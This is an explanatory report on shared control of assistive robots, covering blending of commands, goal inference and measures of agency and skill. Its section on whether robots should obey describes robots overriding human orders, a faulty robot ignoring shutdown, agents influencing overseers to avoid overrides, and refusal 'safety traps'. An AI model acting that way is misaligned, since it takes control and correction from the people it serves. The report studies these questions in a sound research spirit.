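# Shared autonomy: whether an assistant should carry out a person's intended action or the best one

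## What an assistant can do with a person's command

In shared autonomy, or shared control, a person and an automated assistant jointly determine a machine's actions while it runs. It lies between teleoperation, where the machine does whatever the person enters, and full automation, where the machine works alone. Engineers have built it into robot arms for people with paralysis, rehabilitation devices, drones, flight simulators and cars. In all of them, the person's input passes through the assistant, which may change it before the machine moves.

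Designers therefore have to decide whether the assistant should stay close to what the person meant to do or take the action it calculates to be best. These are often the same action. When they differ, "what the person wants" can mean at least five things.

### Five meanings of what the person wants

Suppose a woman in a wheelchair steers a robot arm with a joystick. She wants the blue cup, which stands to the left of the gripper with a tall bottle in between. A red cup stands a short way to the right. She means to push the stick left, but her hand jerks and the stick goes forward.

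Her *command* is forward, the direction she entered. Her *intended action* is left, the direction she would have chosen if she had known exactly what each control does and made no slip. Her *goal* is the blue cup in the gripper, an outcome that several movements can produce. The *best action for that goal* is up, because the gripper can clear the bottle from above, though she may not see this from her chair with the arm in her line of sight. The *best action by the assistant's own measure* may be to the right, if its designers rewarded it for grasping any cup quickly.

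The command is the only one of the five that the assistant records directly. Gopinath (2022), in *Active Intent Disambiguation, Control Interpretation, and Arbitration for Assistive Robotics*, gives three reasons why even the step from command to intended action can go wrong. A novice may forget which control does what, a user with a motor impairment may know the right input but fail to produce it, and the equipment may add noise. One of his examples is the sip-and-puff device, a tube that people with very little movement operate by breath. In one possible set-up, a soft puff moves the arm and a hard puff switches the direction that the device controls. A user who puffs too hard when trying to move the arm therefore enters a different kind of instruction, and executing it faithfully will not produce the intended movement.

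In Gopinath's tabletop scene, only the user knows which object is the target, so the assistant has to infer this goal from the commands. Whether an action is optimal in shared autonomy therefore depends on the goal and on whose measure of success is used.

### States, rewards and values

Researchers usually express such measures in terms of the Markov decision process, a mathematical model of step-by-step choice. *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) also starts from this model. The *state* is the situation at a given moment, here the positions of the gripper, the cups and the bottle. An *action* is one thing the machine can do next. A *reward* is a number that scores what happens, and a *policy* is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The *value* of an action, written Q, is the total future reward expected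 after taking it in a given state. Many models give later rewards somewhat less weight than early ones.

For example, suppose reaching the blue cup earns 10 points and each movement loses 1. Going up and over the bottle takes four movements, so the value of "up" is 10 − 4 = 6. Going left takes three, which would leave 7 points, but there is a one in five chance that the first movement tips the bottle. Tipping it subtracts another 2 points and ends the attempt at −3. The value of "left" is therefore 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × (−3) = 5. Moving forward or right adds two movements, the step itself and another to undo it, so the value of each is 10 − 6 = 4.

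Now change one thing and give 10 points for either cup, with the red one two movements away.

| First movement | Its place in the scene | Value if only the blue cup counts | Value if any cup counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | The command | 4 | 6 |
| Left | The intended action | 5 | 5 |
| Up | Best for her goal | 6 | 6 |
| Right | Best by the assistant's measure | 4 | 8 |

The arithmetic in the last column is as sound as in the one before it, but the assistant would move away from the cup she wants and rank her intended action last. The values in both columns also assume that every later movement will be the best available, but in shared autonomy a person who can make mistakes enters the later commands too.

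### The weighted average

*From Proposal to Execution* (Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2026) describes the general pattern in three stages. One party proposes an action, another evaluates it, possibly under a different objective, and the evaluation determines what the machine executes. The assistant may pass the command through, modify it, replace it or refuse it. The assistant has *overridden* the person whenever the executed action differs from the command, even slightly.

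The simplest modification is a weighted average of the two:

executed action = λ × robot's action + (1 − λ) × command

Here λ is the *robot share*, a number between 0 (full manual control) and 1 (full automation). The first coordinate is forward motion and the second is upward motion, so the woman's command is (1, 0), and an assistant that has correctly worked out her goal proposes (0, 1). With λ = 0.25, the arm executes 0.25 × (0, 1) + 0.75 × (1, 0) = (0.75, 0.25), which is mostly forward, as she entered, with some lift. Her intended action, left, is not part of the result, because the average mixes only her command and the robot's proposal, either of which may differ from what she meant.

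The assistant's share of control can differ from one control to another. *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching* (Srivastava, Iranmanesh et al., 2025) gives the example of a driving-simulator mode in which the assistant has a share of 0.8 in steering and braking and the driver has full control of the throttle. The share can also change from moment to moment. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee et al., 2025) reviews systems that raise or lower the robot's share according to confidence in the inferred goal or nearness to obstacles.

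Averaging is an old idea that roboticists still use with current models. *SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combined joystick commands with the output of a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Fourteen people tried the system in simulation, and thirteen of them also tried it on a real arm. The model had full control unless the person touched the joystick, in which case one of three rules set λ. The first rule fixed λ at 0.5, and the second, takeover, dropped it to 0. The third set λ by agreement, using the formula 1/(1 + e^(−6c)), where c is the cosine of the angle between the person's movement and the model's. λ is therefore close to 1 when the two movements point the same way, 0.5 when they are at right angles, and close to 0 when they are opposed.

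| Rule | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Person alone | 44.0% | 34.5% |
| Fixed half share | 44.0% | 64.3% |
| Takeover | 65.5% | 77.4% |
| Share set by agreement | 75.0% | 67.2% |

A model that almost always failed alone still roughly doubled what people achieved on the real arm, which supports sharing control. In simulation, however, the fixed half share neither raised the success rate nor reduced people's workload. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the workload did not fall probably because one of the simulated tasks required people to push steadily against the model's direction. Under the formula, equal shares of (1, 0) and (−1, 0) come to (0, 0), so the arm stands still. Two sensible routes around a bottle, one on each side, can likewise average to a route straight through it.

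Some actions, such as opening or closing a gripper, can't be averaged. Zhou and colleagues left the gripper out of the formula and handled it separately. For key presses, a designer can average probabilities instead. Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) define blending this way in *Proximal State Nudging*, so λ = 0.25 would mean drawing from the expert's policy a quarter of the time. Other designers don't blend the two actions. *Hierarchical Planning and Policy Shaping Shared Autonomy for Articulated Robots* (2023) contrasts blending with "policy shaping", in which the machine receives only the assistant's action, but the assistant considers the person's command when choosing it. The copilot of Reddy and colleagues also fits this second approach, since it picks the action closest to the pilot's among those of acceptable value.

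The letter α means different things in the original papers. Zhou and colleagues and Farhadi and colleagues use it for the robot share, as do Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*. *Autonomy Infused Teleoperation with Application to BCI Manipulation* (2015) and *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) use it for the person's share. In the cup example, an α of 0.25 therefore yields (0.75, 0.25) under one convention and (0.25, 0.75) under the other. Reddy and colleagues use α for a *tolerance*, which is how far below the best value an action may fall before the copilot refuses it, from 0 (only the best action is accepted) to 1 (any action is accepted). From here on, λ means the robot share and α means the tolerance.

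### Three outcomes and how researchers measure them

*Assisted performance* is how well the task goes while the assistant is helping. It is the easiest outcome to measure. Experimenters count successes and collisions, time the task, or, as Collier and colleagues did, measure how far the gripper travels.

The second outcome covers both what the person does and what they feel. *Engagement* is how much the person keeps contributing, which shows in the amount and quality of their commands. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people using the real arm gave input 43 to 45 percent of the time under the three sharing rules. *Sense of agency* is the experience of causing what happens, and it is usually measured with a questionnaire. Collier and colleagues had participants rate statements such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm".

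Psychologists also test the sense of agency indirectly, through *intentional binding*, people's tendency to underestimate the delay between their own voluntary act and its effect. A larger underestimate supposedly indicates a stronger sense of agency. In the experiments in *Intentional binding decreases during learning* (Seghezzi, Parés-Pujolràs and Haggard, 2025), participants pressed a key, heard a tone 300, 600 or 900 milliseconds later and estimated the delay. The score is the estimate minus the true delay, so an estimate of 520 milliseconds for a 600-millisecond delay scores −80.

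Neither measure is fully reliable. Questionnaire answers shift with a person's alertness and the demands of the task, as *Artificial vibrotactile feedback elicits neural correlates of sense of agency* points out. More seriously, binding may not measure agency. Dewey and Knoblich (2014), in *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency*, gave the same people several tests and found that binding scores correlated with neither another indirect measure nor the explicit ratings. Seghezzi and colleagues found that binding weakened as people learned when to act, though only under some kinds of feedback. It seems safest to treat questionnaire results as evidence of what people report and binding results as evidence of how they perceive time.

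*Unassisted skill* is how well the person does the task alone, so measuring it requires switching the assistant off. *Proximal State Nudging*, by Srivastava and colleagues, reports a racing experiment in which each driver completed two laps alone, two practice laps with or without help, and two more laps alone. The gain is the difference between the first two laps and the last two. A comparison group that practises without help is essential because people improve with repetition anyway.

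*A systematic review and meta-analysis of selected motor learning principles* distinguishes a test straight after practice, which may reflect a temporary effect, from a retention test hours or days later and a transfer test on a changed version of the task. A one-hour session can include a transfer test, but it cannot show what a driver will remember next week.

### Why one outcome is a poor guide to the others

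A success rate measures the person and the assistant together, so it does not show how much of the work the person did or what the person could do alone. *Technology-mediated feedback in instrumental music practice, performance, and learning* describes a similar gap among musicians, where feedback that helps during practice can bring no lasting benefit, or even lead to poorer playing once it stops. In the racing experiment, drivers with blended control had fewer collisions during practice than drivers who practised alone, but their lap times improved less. Srivastava and colleagues suggest this could be because a learner who enters the wrong command and sees a good result may credit the command.

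Agency has no consistent relationship with performance either. Collier and colleagues found that it fell as the robot's share of control rose and paths grew shorter. In *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021) had people follow a moving target with a joystick-controlled cursor, and agency rose with automation until the level passed 90 percent. In *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*, Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues (2026) measured several outcomes in 30 people who directed simulated kitchen robots by gaze and brain signals. Full automation clearly had the lowest workload of the three levels tested, but the sense of being in control did not differ significantly between any two levels after correction for multiple comparisons.

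The outcomes can also affect one another. Reddy and colleagues warn that an assistant that keeps ignoring its user will get worse input, because people steer by watching what their own actions do. Losing engagement can therefore reduce performance. The same result can also count for or against a design, depending on what the user wants. People needed to steer less than half the time, which is a relief to someone who wants a drink but means less practice for someone learning to operate the arm.

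### The ten cases

The cases that follow begin with a mathematical model of a robot that may disobey its supervisor. Next are two robot arms, one that must guess which object its user wants and one whose user wants an object that the robot rates worse or does not know. Two copilots follow the pilot more closely, one by taking the acceptable action nearest to the pilot's own and the other by correcting for the pilot's false beliefs about the controls. An air hockey game then compares guidance toward the player's own move with guidance toward the best move, and another robot arm lets its user set the amount of help. Racing and parking practice tests what drivers can do after the help is removed. The ninth case moves from the laboratory to airliners and production cars, and the last concerns assistants, including coding assistants, that try to keep a person's options open. The report includes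 these ten cases because each follows a different rule for turning a command into an executed action, and because none of the three outcomes could be judged from a single kind of machine.

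## A supervised robot that may disobey an order

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) used a mathematical model to study whether a robot should obey or override a person. At each step, the person gives an order, and the robot either follows it or does something else. "Robot" here means any automated system. In two of the paper's examples, a self-driving car should let its owner take over when she thinks it is driving too fast for the snow, but should not let a child switch to manual driving by accident. The results support some disobedience, though they rest on assumptions about the person and the robot's knowledge that other researchers have since relaxed.

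### The supervision model

The person and the robot share a reward, but only the person knows it. Each action has *features*, numbers that describe it, such as its speed or the noise it makes. The person's preferences are weights on those features, and the reward for an action is the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight. The robot observes the features but not the weights, so it has to infer the weights from the person's orders. Most of the results concern a repeated game in which each situation is independent of the last, so a bad choice reduces the reward once but doesn't make later situations worse.

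A perfectly rational person always orders the action with the highest value, while a *noisily rational* person orders better actions more often than worse ones. Milli and colleagues make the probability of each order proportional to exp(Q/β), where Q is the value of the action. The person almost always orders the best action when β is close to 0 and orders almost at random when β is very large.

*Obedience* is the probability that the robot executes the order. *Autonomy advantage* is the reward expected from the robot's own choice minus the reward expected from following the order. A robot that follows every order has an obedience of 1 and an advantage of 0, so a robot can gain an advantage only by sometimes disobeying.

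Suppose option A is worth 10 points to the person and option B is worth 6, and she orders A 80 percent of the time (a β of about 2.9). Following every order earns 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2 points on average. A robot that has learned her preference always chooses A and earns 10. Its autonomy advantage is 0.8 points, and its obedience is 0.8, because it disobeys one order in five.

### Learning from faulty orders

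The robot has to learn her preference from her orders, which are sometimes wrong. Suppose it starts out considering it equally likely that A is worth 10 and B 6, or the reverse, and it knows that her orders are right 80 percent of the time. It should obey the first order. On the third order, it should choose whichever option she has ordered more often, counting the new order, so it disobeys when the first two orders agree and the third differs.

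If she prefers A, her first three orders are A, A, B in 12.8 percent of cases (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2), and the robot is right to refuse the third and give her A. In another 3.2 percent they are B, B, A, and the robot refuses a correct order, so one in five of its refusals on the third order is a mistake. It still averages 9.58 points on that order, compared with 9.2 for an obedient robot, and its average rises to 9.77 by the fifth.

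The first theorem generalises this. The ideal robot weighs all the evidence, including the current order, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Following the order is always one of its options, so it disobeys only when another action has a higher expected reward. On average, it never does worse than an obedient robot, although it sometimes does worse on a particular order, as it does after B, B, A.

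Milli and colleagues also proved that the ideal robot obeys every order if and only if the person is perfectly rational. If she never errs, every preference that fits her past orders also makes her latest order the best one, so the robot has no reason to disobey. Conversely, as evidence accumulates, the ideal robot's reward approaches that of a person who makes no mistakes. If the robot earns that reward by obeying every order, her orders must already have been that good. The proof assumes that the robot has not ruled out her true preferences from the start and that her way of choosing orders stays the same.

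### What the robot infers from a first order

The ideal robot averages over every possible set of preferences, which takes a lot of computation in a complex environment. With *maximum likelihood*, which takes less computation, the robot adopts the single set of weights that makes the orders so far most probable and ignores any expectations it had beforehand.

The maximum-likelihood method trusts the person's orders at first. Suppose the robot starts out 90 percent sure that she prefers B, and she orders A. For the ideal robot, the probability that she prefers A rises only to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or about 31 percent, so it gives her B. The maximum-likelihood robot considers only which preference makes an order for A most probable, so it gives her A.

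More generally, any robot that acts on an estimate of the person's preferences will follow a first order only if some set of weights makes that order the best choice. Whenever such weights exist, maximum likelihood selects weights that do this, so a robot using it follows the first order whenever any other robot that infers preferences would. The proof requires a very high cap on the size of the weights. Without the cap, larger weights would always make the order slightly more probable, so there would be no maximum.

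Some orders fail even this lenient test. In an example from Milli and colleagues, the robot has three possible actions, with features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The third action is best if the two feature weights add up to a positive number, and the first is best if they add up to a negative number. No weights make the second action better than both others, so the robot will never follow an order to take it.

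Such an order can still be sensible. Suppose the features are the amounts of milk and sugar in a coffee compared with the usual recipe. A person who asks for the usual recipe may like moderate amounts of both. A model that multiplies each amount by a fixed weight cannot represent that preference, so the robot treats the request as a mistake.

Milli and colleagues simulated the maximum-likelihood robot with 10 actions, 10 features and a β of 2, drawing the weights and features at random. The robot earned more than an obedient one. Over time, its advantage rose towards the maximum possible and its obedience fell, until it followed only optimal orders. When the simulated person made more errors, the advantage ended higher but took longer to build up, because her orders were worse evidence of what she wanted.

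### A wrong model of the preferences

In those simulations, the robot had the right list of features. Milli and colleagues then removed features from the robot's model in some runs and added irrelevant ones in others. With features missing, the robot disobeyed too often and could earn less than a robot that followed every order. With extra features, it was more obedient than with the correct model, and its advantage still reached the maximum.

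A person might send a cleaning robot the long way round at night because the short way is noisy. If the robot's model includes distance but not noise, her orders look like repeated mistakes and the robot "corrects" them. Including an irrelevant feature, such as floor colour, has the opposite effect. It gives the robot one more possible explanation for an order, so more orders look justified, and with enough evidence the weight on colour shrinks towards zero. A designer who is unsure what people care about should therefore include too many features rather than too few. This helps only with features the designer can think of. A later case, in which a robot arm's user wants an object the robot does not know, tests what happens when the designer misses one.

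Errors about the person's reliability matter less to a maximum-likelihood robot. If the assumed β is half the true one, all the estimated weights double, so the ranking of the actions stays the same. For the ideal robot, such an error can change the action it chooses. In the example with the 90 percent expectation of B, it refused the first order for A because it assumed she is right 80 percent of the time. Had it assumed 95 percent, the probability that she prefers A would have risen to 68 percent and it would have obeyed.

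Milli and colleagues based a test for missing features on the maximum-likelihood robot's tendency to obey a first order. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks how many it would have followed if it had treated each as the first. With a good model, it should find that it would have followed nearly all of them. If the share is clearly lower, the person is probably responding to something the model leaves out, so the robot keeps obeying. Otherwise, it starts to use its own judgment. In the simulations, this robot earned more reward than the plain maximum-likelihood robot when features were missing and did as well when none were.

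### The defence of obedience

Milli and colleagues concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders but should for now err on the side of obedience. Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) made a stronger case for obedience, using a version of the same model in which the robot's program may contain an error.

In Carey's example, a risky action is worth either 2 points or −50, depending on a preference that only the person knows, and the two cases are equally likely. A safe action is always worth 1. One robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function and computes +54 where the true value is −50. Since 2 and 54 are both more than 1, the faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person orders. The result is a loss of 50 points in 5 percent of all cases, or 2.5 points on average. The other cases add at most 1.45 to the average, so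 the overall average is at most −1.05. A robot that always obeyed would average 1.5.

The first theorem does not apply here because it assumes that the robot draws correct conclusions from the orders. More orders would not help, because they give the robot information about the person's preference, and the error is in how the robot converts that preference into reward. Carey then added a shutdown order, but the faulty robot ignores it for the same reason. The expected total becomes positive (0.9 points) only when the designers hard-code the shutdown so that it bypasses the robot's calculation. Even this protection fails if the robot can take a route on which the shutdown order is not available.

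Carey also found a case in which the ten-order test fails. Suppose the robot's software records a good action and a bad one under the same label. While the person keeps ordering the good one, the robot predicts her orders perfectly and passes the test, but it then takes over and performs the bad one every time.

*CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a later essay, replies that any method can fail if its designers implement it wrongly. "CIRL" is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the wider family of models in which a robot learns a person's goal from her behaviour, and "corrigibility" is a system's readiness to accept correction. The essay also argues that strict deference is undesirable, because a household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug or rinsing each plate would be almost useless. The robot would do better to ask only when it is uncertain, provided its uncertainty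 is accurate.

An earlier model, from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), shows how much depends on that uncertainty. Its robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off. If the action has a 60 percent chance of being worth +10 points and is otherwise worth −10, acting at once is worth 2 points on average and switching off is worth 0. Proposing the action to a person who always decides correctly is worth 6 on average, because she allows the action only when it is worth +10.

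If she decides wrongly 40 percent of the time, proposing is worth only 2, and the robot gains nothing by asking. If the robot is 95 percent sure that the action is good, an error rate of just 5 percent removes the gain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more gradual model of human error and found the same pattern. Their example is a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool alone and should not offer the child an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the result to several other models of limited rationality. In each, a robot supervised by a fallible person defers only if it is uncertain.

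Other changes to the off-switch game also affect whether the robot defers. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* describes a game with a hundred rounds left, in which the person rejects the robot's first proposal by telling it to switch off. The robot does better by staying on and proposing something else. Adding a third reply, "wait", solves this problem because the person can then reject a proposal without ending the game, and the robot can take "off" literally. In the failures the essay examines, the robot typically pauses or waits rather than carrying out the rejected action, so the essay recommends treating corrigibility as a matter of degree.

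The argument about mugs and plates gives a good reason for the robot not to ask constantly, but it does not apply to Carey's main proposal, a small and carefully checked piece of code that stops the robot on command. This code does not require the robot to ask the person anything, and it adds little burden in ordinary use. It also works when the robot is wrong but certain, and therefore would not ask.

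### A person who reacts to the robot

In the supervision model, a person's orders depend only on the situation and her preferences. She does not learn from the results or lose interest, so she gives an order with the same care even after the robot has ignored her last fifty. The reward is also the same whether she or the robot chose the action. The theorems therefore do not cover engagement, the sense of agency or unassisted skill, and the model cannot represent the effect Reddy and colleagues warn about, that people give worse input to an assistant that ignores them.

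The result can reverse if the person also values control. In the example with options A and B, suppose that the annoyance of each override takes c points away from the person. The disobedient robot then averages 10 − 0.2c, while obedience still averages 9.2, so disobedience is worse whenever c is more than 4. Four points is also the difference between the two options, so an override benefits her only if the mistake it corrects matters more to her than being overruled. How much people mind losing control is an empirical question, addressed by the experiment with a robot arm whose user sets the amount of help.

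Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, dropped the assumption that the person ignores the robot when she chooses what to do. In their example, a person and a robot build a shape from four blocks, two of which are already stacked. One possible target needs both remaining blocks at the side. The other, a mixed shape, needs one at the side and one on top. The person places the third block and the robot places the fourth.

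A literal robot interprets her move as if she were working alone. It assumes that she is certain to place her block at the side if she wants both blocks there, and that she does so half the time if she wants the mixed shape, since either position is then equally good. Suppose the robot initially gives a 30 percent probability to her wanting both blocks at the side. When she places her block at the side, this rises to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.35), or 46 percent, so the robot still puts its own block on top and builds the mixed shape. If she places hers on top instead, the robot puts its block at the side, which also produces the mixed shape. Whenever the initial probability is below one third, she cannot get both blocks at the side, wherever she places hers.

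Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's alternative robot assumes that the person chooses her move partly as a signal. If she wanted the mixed shape, she could place her block on top without losing anything, so the robot infers from a block at the side that she wants the other target. It then builds what she wants in one step, whatever it expected beforehand. Their proof of optimality covers only tasks in which every goal has its own signal and the person loses nothing by signalling. It also requires the person to signal. If she wants the mixed shape but places her block at the side without thinking about the robot, the alternative robot builds the wrong shape. She can prevent this next time by placing her block on top, but she has no such remedy with the literal robot.

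A robot can also influence the person who supervises it. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues that an agent that treats its goal as settled and sees no corrective value in an override has a reason to make overrides less likely, which it could do by influencing the people who can override it. A robot that shaped its supervisor's orders could have an obedience of 1, so measuring obedience would not reveal this influence.

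### Robots that know about hazards

Milli and colleagues' ideal robot always obeys a perfectly rational person, but that result depends on her seeing everything relevant that the robot sees. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) removes this condition and shows that a robot may then have a reason not to defer even to a perfectly rational person. In that model, the robot always defers to someone better informed than itself and never to someone less informed.

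A trained guide dog has better information than the person it leads, and it refuses to step into the road when a car is coming. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models shared autonomy on this example. The person knows which moves lead to the goal but not which are harmful, while the assistant knows both. The assistant can only obey or block a move, and blocking leaves everything as it was. It earns a point for blocking a harmful move and loses one for blocking any other.

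These rewards make the assistant obey every harmless order, but they also create what Hornig and Mirsky call a "safety trap". For example, if every crossing on a block is dangerous, a dog earns a point each time it refuses to cross, and its handler stays safe but never arrives. If a safe route exists at the start, the handler can avoid such traps by ordering only moves that lead towards the goal, because the dog loses points for refusing them. The proof of this assumes that hazards never change and that the assistant always recognises them. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) adds that an assistant's freedom to disobey should match its level of autonomy.

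Blocking is a crude response. *When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025) presents a simulated benchmark in which the robot has seven options. It can comply, refuse without a reason, or refuse with a neutral explanation, an expression of concern or a safer suggestion. It can also ask for clarification or propose an alternative without refusing. The benchmark scores how safe these choices are and how they affect a simulated person's trust.

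To set the trust model, Kuzmenko and Shvai asked 54 people to read ten short scenes in which someone gives a robot a risky order, such as lifting a crate that is too heavy for it. On a seven-point scale, the average trust rating was 2.84 when the robot complied, 6.11 when it refused with concern and 6.20 when it refused and suggested something safer. The participants were 22 years old on average and mostly lived in Ukraine. They did not rate a plain refusal, with no reason or suggestion, so the ratings do not separate the effect of refusing from the effect of refusing politely. All ten orders were also clearly dangerous, so the ratings are little guide to the disobedience that Milli and colleagues recommend, in which the robot overrides an order that is harmless but second best.

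In the simulation, a robot that always complied caused harm on 70.2 percent of risky orders. Having the robot refuse whenever the estimated risk passed a fixed threshold reduced this to 25.8 percent. Kuzmenko and Shvai then trained robots by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. They tested these robots with familiar types of simulated people, and also in stress tests with new types of people and changed conditions, such as less accurate risk estimates.

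| Training method | Harm on risky orders, familiar | Harm on risky orders, stress | Refusals per episode, familiar | Refusals per episode, stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.7% | 9.9% | 14.2 | 27.9 |
| With memory of earlier steps | 1.9% | 11.4% | 16.6 | 25.5 |
| Unsafe actions ruled out in advance | 1.3% | 8.3% | 15.6 | 31.2 |
| Explicit limit on violations | 1.5% | 8.9% | 16.9 | 30.1 |

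Under stress, all four robots refused far more often and still caused more harm. The simulated person's trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.94–0.99 to 0.46–0.58. When Kuzmenko and Shvai removed the standard robot's options to ask questions and propose alternatives, harm in familiar conditions rose from 1.7 to 5.0 percent. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its refusals that were justified with the share of orders deserving refusal that it refused, fell from 0.81 to 0.46.

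## A robot arm that must guess which object its user wants

The robot in the supervision model could learn its supervisor's preferences over many orders. A robot arm reaching for a cup has only a few seconds, and its user may want something else next time. Two designs from Carnegie Mellon University handle this differently. *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) describes a robot that predicts one goal and averages its own movement with the user's command. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015), the robot keeps a probability for every goal and makes the movement that should leave the least work to do. The second design was faster, but the first people to use it tended to prefer the earlier one. Both designs need a list of possible goals, and the next case deals with an object that is not on the list.

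### From commands to goals

Suppose a blue cup stands four steps ahead of the gripper and two to the left, and a red cup stands four ahead and two to the right. The gripper can move one step forward, left or right at a time. The robot initially assigns each cup an equal probability of being the one the user wants. The user then pushes the joystick left.

Both designs can treat the user as noisily rational. The probability of a command is proportional to exp(−cost/β), where the cost is the total number of steps to the goal if she starts with that command, and β again measures how error-prone she is. If she wants the blue cup, starting forward or left takes six steps in total and starting right takes eight. For a rather unsteady user, with a β of about 4.9, the probabilities are:

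| Command | If she wants the blue cup | If she wants the red cup |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Left | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| Right | 0.25 | 0.375 |

Bayes' rule multiplies the earlier probability of each goal by the probability of the command given that goal, then rescales the results to add up to 1. After one push to the left, the probability that she wants the blue cup is (0.5 × 0.375)/(0.5 × 0.375 + 0.5 × 0.25), or 60 percent. A second push to the left would raise it to 69 percent. A push forward would change nothing, because she is equally likely to push forward whether she wants the blue cup or the red one.

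*Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2012) compares two simpler predictors. One picks the object nearest to the arm's current position, and the other also uses the starting point. Suppose the user has moved the arm 4 units, and it is now 3 units from a near object and 6 from a far one. The first predictor picks the near object. The near object was 5 units from the start, so reaching it by this route takes 7 units, a detour of 2. The far object was 10 units from the start, and the route to it is still 10 units long, so there is no detour. If the two objects were equally likely at first and probability falls as exp(−detour), the second predictor now gives the far object a probability of 88 percent.

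This shortcut can mislead a robot that is already helping. If the robot moves left because it estimates that the user wants the blue cup, and then counts that movement as evidence, its confidence rises without any new information from her. Javdani and colleagues therefore score only the user's commands, evaluating each one at the arm's position when she entered it.

Early guesses are often wrong even without this error. In *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026) tuned a Bayesian predictor on 1,968 cursor movements and tested it on 194 others. It identified the right target 74.6 percent of the time after a quarter of the path, 91.2 percent after half and 98.7 percent after three quarters. A robot that committed to one goal after a quarter of the path would be wrong about one time in four.

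### Predicting one goal and averaging

In the blending design, the robot picks the most probable goal, plans a movement towards it and estimates its confidence in the prediction. It then executes the weighted average from the first section, in which the robot's share λ grows with that confidence. It repeats these steps as new commands arrive, so the user can change the prediction by steering elsewhere.

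Confidence can be the probability of the predicted goal or depend on distance. Dragan and Srinivasa give the formula max(0, 1 − d/D), where d is the distance to the predicted goal and D is the distance beyond which confidence is zero. If D is four steps and λ equals confidence, the robot gives no help at the start of the cup example, because both cups are six steps away, so the gripper moves left as the user commanded. λ is 0.25 three steps from the predicted cup and 0.75 one step away.

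A designer can also make the robot more timid, so that it takes a small share of control even when it is confident, or more aggressive, so that it takes a large share even when it is unsure. Timid help may come too late to be useful, while aggressive help can pull the arm towards the wrong object.

Dragan and Srinivasa proved that a user whose command cancels out the robot's movement can escape the standstill with a different command, except in two extreme cases. In one, the robot answers every command with a movement that exactly cancels it. In the other, the robot has full control and stays still whatever command she gives.

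Wrong predictions are a more practical problem. In *Learning Arbitration for Shared Autonomy by Hindsight Data Aggregation* (2019), Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice had eight people steer a simulated gripper with hand movements. Blending shortened the task in empty scenes but slightly lengthened it in scenes with obstacles. The researchers had trained the predictor without obstacles, so when users curved around one, it often predicted that they were reaching for a different object, and they had to "fight" the controller.

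Oh and colleagues also tried to learn the robot's share from experience. After each attempt, when the real goal was known, they calculated which share would have brought the actual movement closest to the best one. They trained a neural network to predict that share, using attempts in which people were already working with the assistant. In a second test, with five people and no obstacles, performance improved as the network learned from more attempts, and the network gave control back to the user when the prediction was wrong. But overall it did about as well as the hand-written rule.

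### Acting on every goal at once

A robot that keeps a probability for every goal can help before it knows which one is right. Javdani and colleagues model the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which part of the state, here the user's goal, is hidden. Finding the exact best movement would take too much computation while the arm is moving, because the robot would have to consider every command the user might enter next, how each would change the probabilities, what it should do then, and so on.

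*Hindsight optimisation* replaces this with an easier problem. The robot assumes that it will learn the goal immediately after its next movement. For each goal, it calculates the cost of making that movement and then proceeding in the best way, and it averages these costs using the current probabilities:

expected cost of a movement = sum over goals of (probability of the goal × cost of reaching it after that movement)

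After the user's first push to the left, the robot compares three movements. Each uses one step, so only the steps left afterwards matter.

| Movement | Steps left to blue | Steps left to red | Expected steps left at 60% and 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| Left | 5 | 7 | 5.8 |
| Right | 7 | 5 | 6.2 |

The robot moves forward, although she pushed left, because both cups are four steps ahead and a forward step is useful whichever she wants. It chooses the movement that best serves her likely goals, and her command affects this choice only by changing the probabilities from 50–50 to 60–40. Blending, in contrast, includes the command itself in the executed movement whenever λ is below 1.

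The version that Javdani and colleagues tested uses the command as evidence of the goal, but also penalizes the robot for departing from it. The penalty equals the squared difference between the command and the executed movement. In the cup example, the robot would go left as commanded if the penalty for going forward were worth more than 0.8 steps. The size of the penalty therefore determines how far the robot may depart from the command to pursue the goal in its own way.

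The two designs behave more alike when no movement serves both goals. Suppose the gripper is now midway between the cups. Moving left brings it closer to blue and takes it farther from red by the same amount. With the squared penalty, the robot adds to the user's input a push towards the more likely cup, proportional to the difference between the two probabilities. At 60–40 the difference is 0.2, so the push is a fifth as strong as it would be if the robot were certain.

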